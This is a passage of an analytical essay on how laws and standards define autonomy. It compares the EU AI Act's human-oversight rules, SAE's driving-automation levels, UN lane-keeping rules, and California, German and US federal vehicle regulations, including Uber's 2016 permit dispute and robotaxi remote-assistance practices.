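| Chess program that searches for moves by fixed rules | Yes | No | No |
| CV-ranking tool with every score reviewed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that screens applicants overnight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

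The chess program can play a whole game without anyone choosing a move for it, yet the Commission excludes it as a "classical heuristic", a problem-solving method built on predefined rules. The Act does cover the CV tool, which cannot get anyone an interview by itself. In every row, the inference column alone is enough to determine whether the Act covers the system. If the Commission is correct that inference brings about autonomy, this will always be true, because any machine that infers will already have the independence that the definition requires.

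Practising lawyers seem to have reached the same conclusion. Data Protection Report, a legal blog that reviewed the draft guidelines, treats inference as the core of the definition and finds it hard to distinguish inferring from inferring "in a narrow manner". It points out that the draft appeared to exclude long-established statistical methods such as logistic regression, which lenders use to score borrowers. The final version keeps that wording. A lender's regression model that refused loans without human review might then fall outside the Act, while a newer model would fall inside it even if a loan officer checked every score.

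The condition still has two advantages. First, it leaves the level of autonomy to matter after a system is in scope. That level affects how much oversight Article 14 requires, and according to the Commission it can be decisive when officials designate a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies most agents, as posing a systemic risk. Second, a low threshold makes the Act harder to avoid. If Article 3(1) had required "substantial" independence, the employer with the CV tool could have argued that the tool had too little because a recruiter reviewed every score. The company would have avoided the Act by hiring a reviewer, and nothing in the Act would have required that reviewer to understand the scores or have the authority to reject them.

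The complaint is right about scope, but I don't think this is much of a defect. Conventus Law suspects the vagueness may not matter much in practice, because the heavy duties fall on a few narrow categories whose technology will often clearly be AI. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

### Whether degrees avoid the contradiction

The definition does not strictly contradict Article 14, because it excludes only fully manual operation, and Article 14 does not require anything close to that. Even if the recruiter checks all 300 scores, the tool still meets the definition. The fully autonomous extreme does not create a contradiction either, because the Commission describes it by what systems are capable of. If a provider built a high-risk system that nobody could interrupt, the Act would still cover it and the provider would be in breach,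 which is how a prohibition normally works.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, by contrast, describes a "human-out-of-the-loop" arrangement as one in which the AI system has full control "without the option of human override". This is the exclusion reading, so a law that used it to define its scope and then added Article 14 would contradict itself.

Treating autonomy as a matter of degree moves a difficulty into Article 14, because oversight lowers the autonomy that calls for it. If a regulator measures the CV tool's autonomy as the employer uses it, a recruiter who checks every score keeps the level low, and a low level justifies dropping the checks, which raises it again. The regulator can avoid this circle by measuring what the tool could do without a recruiter. The Commission's guidelines lean toward this second measure, since they connect oversight to systems with the "capability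 to operate with limited or no human intervention". But Article 14 does not define "level of autonomy", and a provider that wanted lighter duties would have a reason to prefer measuring autonomy in use.

### A stricter test from ISO

The 2022 standard ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out basic AI vocabulary, defines "autonomous" much more narrowly. A system must be able to change its own goal, or the domain it is meant to work in, without outside control. Systems that cannot do this have some level of automation instead. The CV tool is not autonomous under this definition because it cannot switch from ranking applicants to setting their salaries. The overnight agent probably isn't either. It chooses its own steps, and perhaps its own intermediate goals, but the employer set its overall task. Hardly any system that the Act regulates would be autonomous in this sense.

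The standard's test also differs from the one in ISO's own robotics vocabulary. Under the robotics vocabulary, a delivery robot is autonomous if it can do its intended task without human intervention, but under the AI vocabulary the same robot is only automated unless it can give itself a different task.

In its guidelines, the Commission relies on ISO/IEC 22989 only for the meaning of inference, which it says is consistent with its own. It does not mention the standard's definition of autonomy, which conflicts with its own. EU legislators had good reason to avoid that definition. The Act classifies systems by the purpose the provider intends, and a system that could pick a new purpose for itself would be hard to classify. Using the standard's definition to set the Act's scope would also have left out nearly all the software that worries regulators now, including the CV tool.

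### Agents and effective oversight

The claim that oversight and agents are incompatible rests on risk assessment as well as on the definition. *Global AI Governance Overview* notes that the Commission may consider "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously" when it assesses risk. More autonomous systems are then more likely to be classified as high-risk, and so to face more of the oversight they are built to do without. The overview's conclusion calls this a "fundamental contradiction".

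That overstates the effect. The Commission considers the extent of a system's autonomy, among other criteria, when deciding whether to add new uses to the high-risk list. For a use already on the list, a system's independence, including how long it runs on its own, doesn't affect its classification, just as the recruiter's review didn't.

The word "effectively" is the harder problem. If the overnight agent takes an action every ten seconds, it takes 2,160 actions in six hours. An overseer who spent half a minute on each would need 18 hours, so they could not review everything. But if only 40 of those actions are messages to candidates, approving each one in advance takes 20 minutes. A stop button is little help with these messages because nobody can reverse a rejection that a candidate has already read, whereas the overseer can undo most of the other 2,120 actions the next morning. This arrangement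 looks compatible with Article 14 and leaves the agent working alone for nearly all of the six hours, but whether a regulator would call it effective is unknown.

The Commission has issued little that would settle this. It describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) reports that the final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, published in July, contain wording aimed at agents, but those duties cover matters such as the labelling of AI-generated content. The Act also obliges the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which would be the natural place for an answer.

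*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) calls "levels of autonomy" a fallacy. It compares how eleven frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the OECD's principles, describe agentic AI, and checks them against six developers' documentation. According to the paper, a chatbot becomes an agent when a developer places the model in a loop, not when people gradually withdraw. In the loop, software reads the model's text as a command, carries it out with an external tool, feeds back the result and repeats. The paper argues that regulators should look at the loop, the tools and the permissions that the developer grants.

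This is good advice about oversight, since nearly everything in the overnight example depends on whether the agent may send email without asking. It works less well as a replacement for degrees. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition describes an agentic system as acting "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", and "minimal" is as much a matter of degree as "some". They also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the resulting command. The employer's agent has that step for 40 of its actions and lacks it for 2,120, although it runs the same loop throughout.

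## Who performs the driving task: the SAE levels

The EU AI Act treats independence from people as a matter of degree. The car industry's standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), instead lists the tasks that make up driving and classifies systems by whether a person or the system does each one. SAE first issued the standard in 2014 and wrote the current edition, dated April 2021 in its catalogue, with ISO.

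### The task, the domain and the fallback

The *dynamic driving task* is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It excludes deciding where and when to travel, so a passenger who gives a robotaxi an address is not driving.

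The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as place, weather, speed and traffic. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. A person can respond by driving the car or by bringing it to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop. An automated system's fallback is always to bring the car to such a stop.

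| Level | Who steers, accelerates and brakes | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited domain |
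| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Automatic emergency braking belongs to Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it manages speed while the driver steers. At Level 2 the system controls both speed and steering, but it cannot recognise everything on the road, so the driver has to keep watching. From Level 3 upwards SAE calls the technology an *automated driving system*, because it performs the whole driving task while switched on.

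Each SAE level applies to a feature, so one car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The levels don't rank how advanced the technology is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, yet SAE considers a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather much harder to build. SAE also forbids fractions such as "Level 2.5" because they would make it unclear who is responsible for which job.

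### Why SAE rejects "autonomous"

J3016 avoids the word "autonomous". SAE explains that the word was used in robotics and AI research for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions by themselves. People then stretched it to cover automation in general, which obscured whether a vehicle depends on anything outside it. SAE would call a driving system "cooperative" rather than autonomous if it needs communication or cooperation with outside entities for important functions. SAE also objects that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

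Few people have followed SAE's advice. *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes cars that perform driving tasks "autonomously", and the robotaxi company Waymo calls its service fully autonomous. Yet Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, and J3016 defines remote assistance as help with a situation the system "cannot manage". If finishing a trip counts as an important function, a robotaxi that sometimes needs such help to finish one is cooperative rather than autonomous.

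The test has little to do with human oversight. A car that relied on an outside computer for essential data would be cooperative even if no person were involved. A Level 3 car that carried all its own sensors and maps could count as autonomous, even though someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. SAE was right to drop "autonomous" from a standard about who performs the driving task.

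### Level 3: responding without watching

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat becomes a *fallback-ready user*. They must be qualified and able to drive, and must respond when the system asks them to take over, but they don't have to supervise the system. SAE compares this to the way people can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it.

The user must also respond to obvious failures that the system may not report, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left. They don't have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because that doesn't affect the system's driving. A user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, since SAE assigns roles by how the maker designed the feature, not by how people behave.

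Level 3 therefore combines the monitoring reading of autonomy with a duty to be able to step in, so a lot depends on how early the alarm comes. Under J3016, the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the alarm, a period that regulators had to define more exactly.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h and has been 130 km/h since 4 January 2023, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop.

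The regulation defines such a system as one that controls the car "for extended periods without the need for further driver input", but it also requires a driver. The car must check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and it must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it must demand that the driver take over. If the driver is using the car's built-in screen for something else, the car must end that activity as soon as a demand begins.

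The car keeps driving after the demand, and the warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver does nothing, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down covers about 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car would travel about 524 metres between the first warning and the stop. At the old limit of 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 201 metres.

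The driver does not always get the ten seconds. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows the system to fall short of some requirements. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching them. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the system has to brake or steer while the driver is still looking up. This handover is much safer than the one in the Uber test car, which relied on its driver to prevent the crash.

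SAE distinguishes Level 4 from a Level 3 car that can stop by itself when its user doesn't respond, though the two look much alike. A Level 3 feature may perform the fallback in some circumstances, but a Level 4 feature must be able to do so whenever necessary. If a Level 3 user ignores a request, SAE classes the resulting stop as a "failure mitigation strategy", a vehicle function that lies outside the levels.

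The second reply is weaker because SAE also accepts a stop in the car's own lane as a minimal risk condition at Level 4. In addition, the UN regulation requires the driving system itself to perform the stop and look for the least risky place. Two cars could stop in the same lane in the same way, and SAE would call one stop a fallback and the other a mitigation. The levels differ here because the Level 3 maker still relies on a person for some failures.

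### Level 4: advice and driving from a desk

Nobody in a Level 4 car has to be ready to drive, but people elsewhere may still help. The 2021 edition of J3016 added definitions for two kinds of remote help. In an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair called this one of the edition's more important changes. In *remote assistance*, a person gives information or advice when the car meets something it cannot handle, but the car does all the driving. In *remote driving*, a person performs at least part of the driving task or the fallback in real time.

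Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid centre line and sends a remote worker a request to cross the line.

| What the worker does | Role in J3016 | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes, and the car decides when the road is clear and steers itself round | Remote assistant | Level 4 |
| Steers the car round the lorry from a desk | Remote driver | The manoeuvre isn't automated, but the feature is still Level 4 if the car can always reach a safe stop by itself |
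| Has to take over because the car cannot always reach a safe stop by itself | Remote fallback-ready user, then remote driver | Level 3 |

A car keeps its SAE level if a remote driver moves it after it has parked itself safely. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down and parks at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it back to its depot.

The distinction between advising and driving is less clear than the table suggests. SAE's list of driving subtasks includes recognising and classifying objects and planning manoeuvres. In another of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant has classified an object, yet SAE holds that the car performs the complete driving task even when a person assists it. The best defence is that the task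 covers only real-time work. A person who answers one question for a stationary car isn't doing that work, and the car must still detect a cyclist who appears after the answer arrives.

Companies rely on the same division of work. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent seven firms questions about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck will act on it only if it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox described similar arrangements. Tesla, however, lets its staff drive a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits them to 10 miles per hour.

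Waymo said in a letter that it doesn't use remote driving, and that an outside auditor had checked its work against the industry's definition of remote assistance. But it has built a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Whether using it would count as remote driving depends on who is watching the road while the car moves, and the letter doesn't make that clear.

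All seven firms said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works best against hazards the car can detect itself. Waymo, for example, describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had seen a cyclist about to enter it. In the solid-line case, the car can check for oncoming traffic, but it asked about the line because it couldn't answer that question alone, so it would have trouble noticing a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a similar case in which federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

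### How often the cars ask

Markey's office asked all seven firms how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Several called the figure confidential. Waymo said only that requests per mile have fallen, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

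Waymo's staffing puts a rough ceiling on the remote help each ride can get. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for about every 43 of its 3,000 vehicles. Those vehicles provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. The real figure must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and do other work. So the agents could not have watched every trip, but the average ride could still include several short exchanges.

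The California DMV reported more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, along with each "disengagement", when a safety driver took control. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, counted 174 disengagements for Waymo in about 3.35 million miles, or about one every 19,000 miles. These figures don't measure how often a driverless car requests advice from a remote worker.

Markey's office treats the missing rate as key to the cars' "true level of autonomy". That is reasonable in the everyday sense of the word, but under J3016 the number of requests doesn't affect the level. A car that asks for advice fifty times a day is Level 4 if it can always stop safely without an answer, while a car that relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3.

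Several firms said that their cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office sees this as a sign that the cars depend on people. Under SAE's definitions, however, a Level 4 car should do this, because the ability to reach a safe stop unaided distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3. The office is still right to worry about safety, since a stopped car can itself be a hazard, but pulling over isn't evidence that the firms have the level wrong.

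### Whether dividing the task avoids the contradiction

J3016 defines Levels 1 to 3 partly by what a person is expected to do. Its summary of Levels 4 and 5 describes a system that drives "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". This is a capability reading because it concerns what the system needs, and a person may still be present.

SAE applies the same principle to testing. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it. By this rule, Chesterman's Level 2 label for the Uber test car would be wrong if Uber was designing the system to work without a driver.

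*Driverless operation* is the SAE term closest to a definition by absence. It means that a vehicle is empty or that nobody on board is a driver or fallback-ready user. Since 2021 SAE has allowed a Level 3 vehicle to operate this way with its fallback-ready user somewhere else, so a car can be "driverless" while someone in an office must be ready to drive it at short notice. The definition is consistent because it applies only to people in the vehicle, but a legislator who borrowed the word without the definition might well not expect it to allow a remote user.

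This consistency was fairly easy to achieve. J3016 is voluntary and, in SAE's words, "imposes no requirements", so it has no oversight duties for its definitions to contradict. UN Regulation 157 does impose duties, which makes consistency harder, but it also avoids contradiction by dividing the task. A system can drive without needing a driver's input while a driver sits ready to give some. This division still leaves boundary disputes, such as whether identifying the empty bag is part of driving.

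### The maker chooses the level

A more serious objection is that J3016 lets the manufacturer determine a feature's level. SAE says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The level reflects what the maker designed the feature to do, together with the instructions it gives users. Suppose two companies sell software that drives equally well on motorways. One tells its customers to watch the road at all times and calls the feature Level 2, while the other tells them they may read until the car alerts them to take over, and calls it Level 3. If a statute applies only from Level 3 upwards, as some US state laws roughly do, the first company has avoided it through an instruction in the owner's manual.

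SAE's defence is that no set of tests could conclusively establish a level. A test can show that a car stopped safely on a thousand occasions, but not that it always will. SAE also doesn't want a single failure to change a feature's level, so a Level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to Level 4. A level based on observed behaviour would have the same weakness as the conduct reading, because a car could change its legal category mid-journey.

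That defence justifies looking at design but not taking the maker's word for it, because outsiders can examine whether engineers built a car to stop safely without help. SAE accepts that one may say a feature "does not meet the definition of Level 4" if it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback. A regulator could check this from the design documents and the records of remote sessions. The seven firms told Markey that they log these sessions, but Waymo and several others declined to publish details of the incidents in which remote help played a part.

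## No one monitoring the road: vehicle statutes

California defined autonomous vehicles in 2012, two years before SAE published its levels. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by LegiScan, defines "autonomous technology" as technology with the "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator, and an autonomous vehicle as any vehicle with that technology built in. The definition excludes cars with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic braking and similar aids if the aids can't drive the car without a person. A hands-free Level 2 system therefore doesn't count, because the driver must still pay attention.

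The section treats autonomy as a "capability", so a car stays autonomous when somebody is watching it, and even when it is parked.

### A supervisor in place of a driver

German law has allowed cars without drivers since July 2021, when the Act on Autonomous Driving amended the Road Traffic Act. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes it as the first national framework for Level 4 vehicles. The amended law covers a vehicle that can perform the driving task by itself, in a defined operating area, without a person driving it. The drafters used the verb *kann* ("can"), so the definition again fits the capability reading.

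The German law replaces the driver with a *technical supervisor*, who must be a natural person and can deactivate the vehicle or enable its manoeuvres from outside (Library of Congress, 2021). SAE classes a person who approves a manoeuvre but leaves the car to carry it out as a remote assistant, not a remote driver. The vehicle's registered keeper must buy extra liability insurance for the supervisor. According to Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving*, the government created the role because international rules require a responsible person. The Vienna Convention still assumes that every moving vehicle has a driver.

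Law firms differ on how closely the supervisor must watch the vehicle. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* describes a supervisor who must monitor the vehicle and switch it off if difficulties arise. Simmons & Simmons, writing about the draft, reported that the supervisor need not monitor permanently, and Luther describes a person who must be able to intervene in an emergency. The looser accounts fit the Act better, because the vehicle has to signal when it needs a decision. A company with 30 shuttles on the road would need 30 supervisors at a time if each had to watch one vehicle constantly, but far fewer if supervisors only had to respond when a shuttle signaled.

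Neither version contradicts the definition, because both leave the shuttle able to drive itself.

### Two categories in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets safety requirements for new motor vehicles and defines two kinds of self-driving vehicle. An "automated vehicle" moves "autonomously for certain periods of time without continuous driver supervision", but "driver intervention is still expected or required". A "fully automated vehicle" is "designed and constructed to move autonomously without any driver supervision".

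Despite their references to supervision, both definitions use a form of the capability reading. They depend on how the maker designed the vehicle, and an engineer who rides along and watches doesn't change the design. For the first category, legislators included the human in the scope definition, as Iowa did with its delivery robots, so a duty to take over can't contradict it. For the second, they removed that duty. When the European Commission wrote the detailed approval rules in 2022, it noted that systems for checking whether a driver is available should not apply to fully automated vehicles. The approval scheme allows for a remote operator who can intervene, but that person isn't a driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the approval rules in March 2026 but could not change the definitions, which are in a higher-ranking act.

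The EU definitions have a different weakness. They classify whole vehicles, whereas SAE classifies features. A car that a person drives to a garage and that then parks itself while its owner walks away seems to fit both categories.

| Law | Defining words | Reading | Role it gives people | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | "capability to drive" without control or monitoring | Capability | During early testing, a driver watches and can take over | None |
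| Germany | Can drive itself without a person driving | Capability | A supervisor can switch the vehicle off | None |
| EU, automated | "driver intervention is still expected or required" | Capability, for limited periods | A driver takes over when needed | None |
| EU, fully automated | "without any driver supervision" | Capability, by design | No driver; a remote operator may intervene | None |

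### Why a test car needs someone to watch it

California seems at first to have the sharpest conflict of the three, because it defines a class of cars by their ability to drive with nobody monitoring and then requires somebody to monitor them when a company starts testing. The company needs a "drivered" permit, which requires a test driver behind the wheel. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the testing rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, this driver is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over at any time.

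The two rules are consistent because the definition concerns the technology and the permit concerns how a company uses it. A company can later apply for a "driverless" permit and remove the test driver. The same car, with the same software, is an autonomous vehicle under both permits.

The rules use the conduct reading in one place, the definition of "autonomous mode", where it does no harm. The California DMV's early regulations (2014) defined the mode as driving "without active physical control" by someone in the driver's seat. A test driver who grabs the wheel ends the mode, but the car remains an autonomous vehicle and the company still needs its permit. The conduct reading suits a mode, which is supposed to start and stop, but it would make the permit requirement useless, because the requirement would lapse whenever the driver braked.

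Companies test cars because they don't yet know whether the cars can drive safely alone. A prototype that still needs its test driver arguably lacks the "capability" that section 38750 requires.

### Uber's week in San Francisco

On Wednesday, December 14, 2016, Uber began offering passengers rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an operator in each driver's seat but no permit. Within hours the DMV threatened legal action if Uber didn't get one, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016). Uber refused, arguing that cars that still required an operator in the driver's seat did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle, KQED reported. It also compared its cars with Teslas running the optional Autopilot system, which needed no permit. According to an AFP report in Rappler, Uber argued that both had the same autonomy capabilities.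 Uber defied the state again that Friday, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying the state had issued them improperly because the cars weren't marked as test vehicles (CapRadio, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*, 2016). It invited Uber to apply for a permit. Uber stopped the pilot the same day, one week after it began (DW, *Uber in SF squabble*, 2016). The company continued testing in Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

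Uber's argument was stronger than the outcome suggests. The statute covered technology that "has" the capability, and Uber had told its operators to take the wheel for right turns across bike lanes while engineers worked on the problem. The DMV's regulations at the time covered capable technology "whether or not the technology is engaged". That wording made the operator's presence irrelevant but did not refute Uber's claim that the car needed an operator.

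The stronger objection to Uber's reading is that it would have left the testing rules with almost nothing to regulate. The state required a test driver because the cars might still need one. If needing a driver exempted a car from the law, permits for supervised testing would apply only to cars that no longer needed supervision, and companies could test their least reliable cars on public roads without a permit. No court ruled on the point, because the DMV stopped the tests by revoking the cars' registrations.

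The comparison with Tesla is harder to dismiss. SAE would separate the two by design intent, because Uber was building a car to drive without a human driver, while Tesla sold Autopilot as a driver aid. But section 38750 refers to capability and doesn't mention intent, so two cars with equally capable software should have had the same legal status.

### Two attempts at a repair

A little over a year later, the California DMV (2018) deleted the capability wording from its definition of a test vehicle. The new definition, published in California DMV (2020), covers vehicles with technology that can do all the driving but "requires" continuous supervision by a test driver or a remote operator. Uber's argument no longer works, because needing a supervisor now puts a car inside the definition.

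The definition of a test vehicle also came close to a strict contradiction. The next paragraph excluded driver-assistance systems that can't perform the driving task "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person". If "requires" in the definition describes what the technology needs, a test vehicle had to need continuous supervision and also be able to drive without active monitoring. No car could do both unless supervising is something less than monitoring. The definition works only if "requires" means that the rules demand a supervisor. Companies evidently read it that way, because they held permits and logged millions of miles under it.

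In its January draft, the California DMV (2026) struck out "requires" and restored "capable of operating without" control or monitoring by a person. Under both the draft and the adopted version, having someone in the vehicle to monitor it and perform the fallback "shall not affect" whether it is a test vehicle. An autonomous vehicle is now one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at SAE Levels 3 to 5. This definition would have covered Uber's cars in 2016.

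The new rules also reduce the manufacturer's power to choose the level of its own features. To decide whether a car has a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature, the DMV may use any relevant information, such as demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. For example, it could use a chief executive's televised claim that a car drives itself as evidence against the company's own manual.

The new sentence about monitors covers only people in the vehicle, so it doesn't directly deal with a car that needs constant watching from an office. The words "designed with the goal" appear in a regulation, but the underlying statute still refers only to capability, so a company could argue that the DMV has exceeded its powers. An amended version of the California Legislature's 2024 bill *AB1777* would have strengthened the DMV's position on the levels by writing Levels 3 to 5 into section 38750 itself.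 The 2026 rules already face a lawsuit from a union rather than a company. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, filed a suit seeking the rules' repeal days before Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks.

### Tesla stays at Level 2

For years Tesla has taken the position that Uber wanted, classing "Full Self-Driving", the software it sells to drivers, as Level 2 driver assistance. In July 2025 it opened a "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) describes this as a chauffeur service whose human drivers used the software. According to San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*, the state's utilities commission, which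 regulates paid rides, said Tesla had no approval to carry passengers autonomously, with or without a driver, and hadn't applied for any.

Tesla holds California's entry-level testing permit, but in February 2026 Reuters found that it had logged no autonomous test miles in the state for six years in a row, and only 562 since 2016. Draft rules would have required 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a company could apply to test without one, and Tesla had driven about 1% of that. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles and won seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, when it received permission to charge for driverless rides.

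The classification has spared Tesla the permits, test reports and operating limits that California imposes on autonomous vehicles, but it also means that the company's customers' supervised miles do not count towards the right to remove the driver. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has consulted for the DMV, told Reuters that on driverless cars "regulators are ready, and they are not".

The limits can be expensive for companies that accept the "autonomous" label. In November 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States after a California ban, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). By contrast, a driver using a Level 2 system needs no state permit for it and can switch it on wherever the software allows.

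Calling a system Level 2 avoids less regulation in Europe, because the manufacturer moves from one set of approval rules to another. Pinsent Masons describes a separate regulation for systems that help a driver control the car "on a sustained basis" without taking over the whole task. It sets safety and performance requirements, and the driver has to monitor the surroundings and intervene when necessary. The United Nations forum behind the lane-keeping regulation has also prepared a regulation for automated driving systems in general.

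### One crash, reported two ways

The line between Level 2 and Level 3 also affects which crashes companies must report to the US government. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes if their system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and sets stricter reporting rules for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) than for Level 2 systems.

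| What the crash involved | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a tow truck removed a vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
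| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

Suppose that on 3 March a car pulls out and hits a parked van, breaking its own front wheel. Nobody is hurt and no air bag opens, but the car needs a tow. The software was steering and braking, and the company learns of the crash within minutes. If the company designed the software as a Level 4 system, it must report the crash by 8 March. If it designed the same software as a Level 2 system, for use by an attentive driver, it never has to report the crash. If the car had not needed a tow and the repairs had cost $4,000, the company would have until 15 April to report under the Level 4 design and would still not have to report under the Level 2 design. It would have to report within five days under both designs only if the car had struck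 a cyclist or caused one of the other serious outcomes.

Until June 2025 the Level 2 company would also have had to report the tow. Consumer Reports criticised NHTSA for dropping that requirement, arguing that the agency should strengthen the programme so that regulators have the data to protect consumers. In its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA justifies the stricter rule for automated driving systems by their higher level of automation and because some of these vehicles run without drivers. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it makes the public figures a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of system. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner calls. NHTSA adds that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

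The federal definition in NHTSA's order directly addresses Uber's argument. A system capable of the whole driving task counts as automated "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", and a prototype counts if its maker intends the mature version to be an automated driving system. The order gives safety operators no duties, so the definition does not contradict any oversight requirement.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long promised that the company's software will one day drive without supervision, so the supervised version could arguably fall under the prototype clause. The argument is weak for the software Tesla sells to the public as a finished driver-assistance product, but stronger for cars in which Tesla employees ride as monitors while the company prepares to operate without them.

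The tow-away rule applies to any crash that involves a vehicle "equipped with" an automated driving system. Read literally, this stricter rule covers a car with both a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 2 feature for other roads, even if only the Level 2 feature was on. NHTSA's web page instead refers to systems "in use", which suggests the agency may not have meant to cover such crashes. Reporting them would still be safer, since a company that reports late risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

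### With the driver gone

Tesla's position changed during 2026. In August its cars in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without human supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Two weeks later the company announced a total of one million unsupervised miles, which Dow (2026) called a sharp increase from six weeks earlier in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Nevada approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. In the first year, Tesla may operate up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" and the other two up to 1,000 each (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*).

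The same company runs an unsupervised service in Texas and has permission for thousands of fully autonomous cars in Nevada, but in February its Bay Area service still depended on human drivers. The difference reflects the states' rules as well as the software. According to Reuters, Texas has far fewer regulatory barriers than California.

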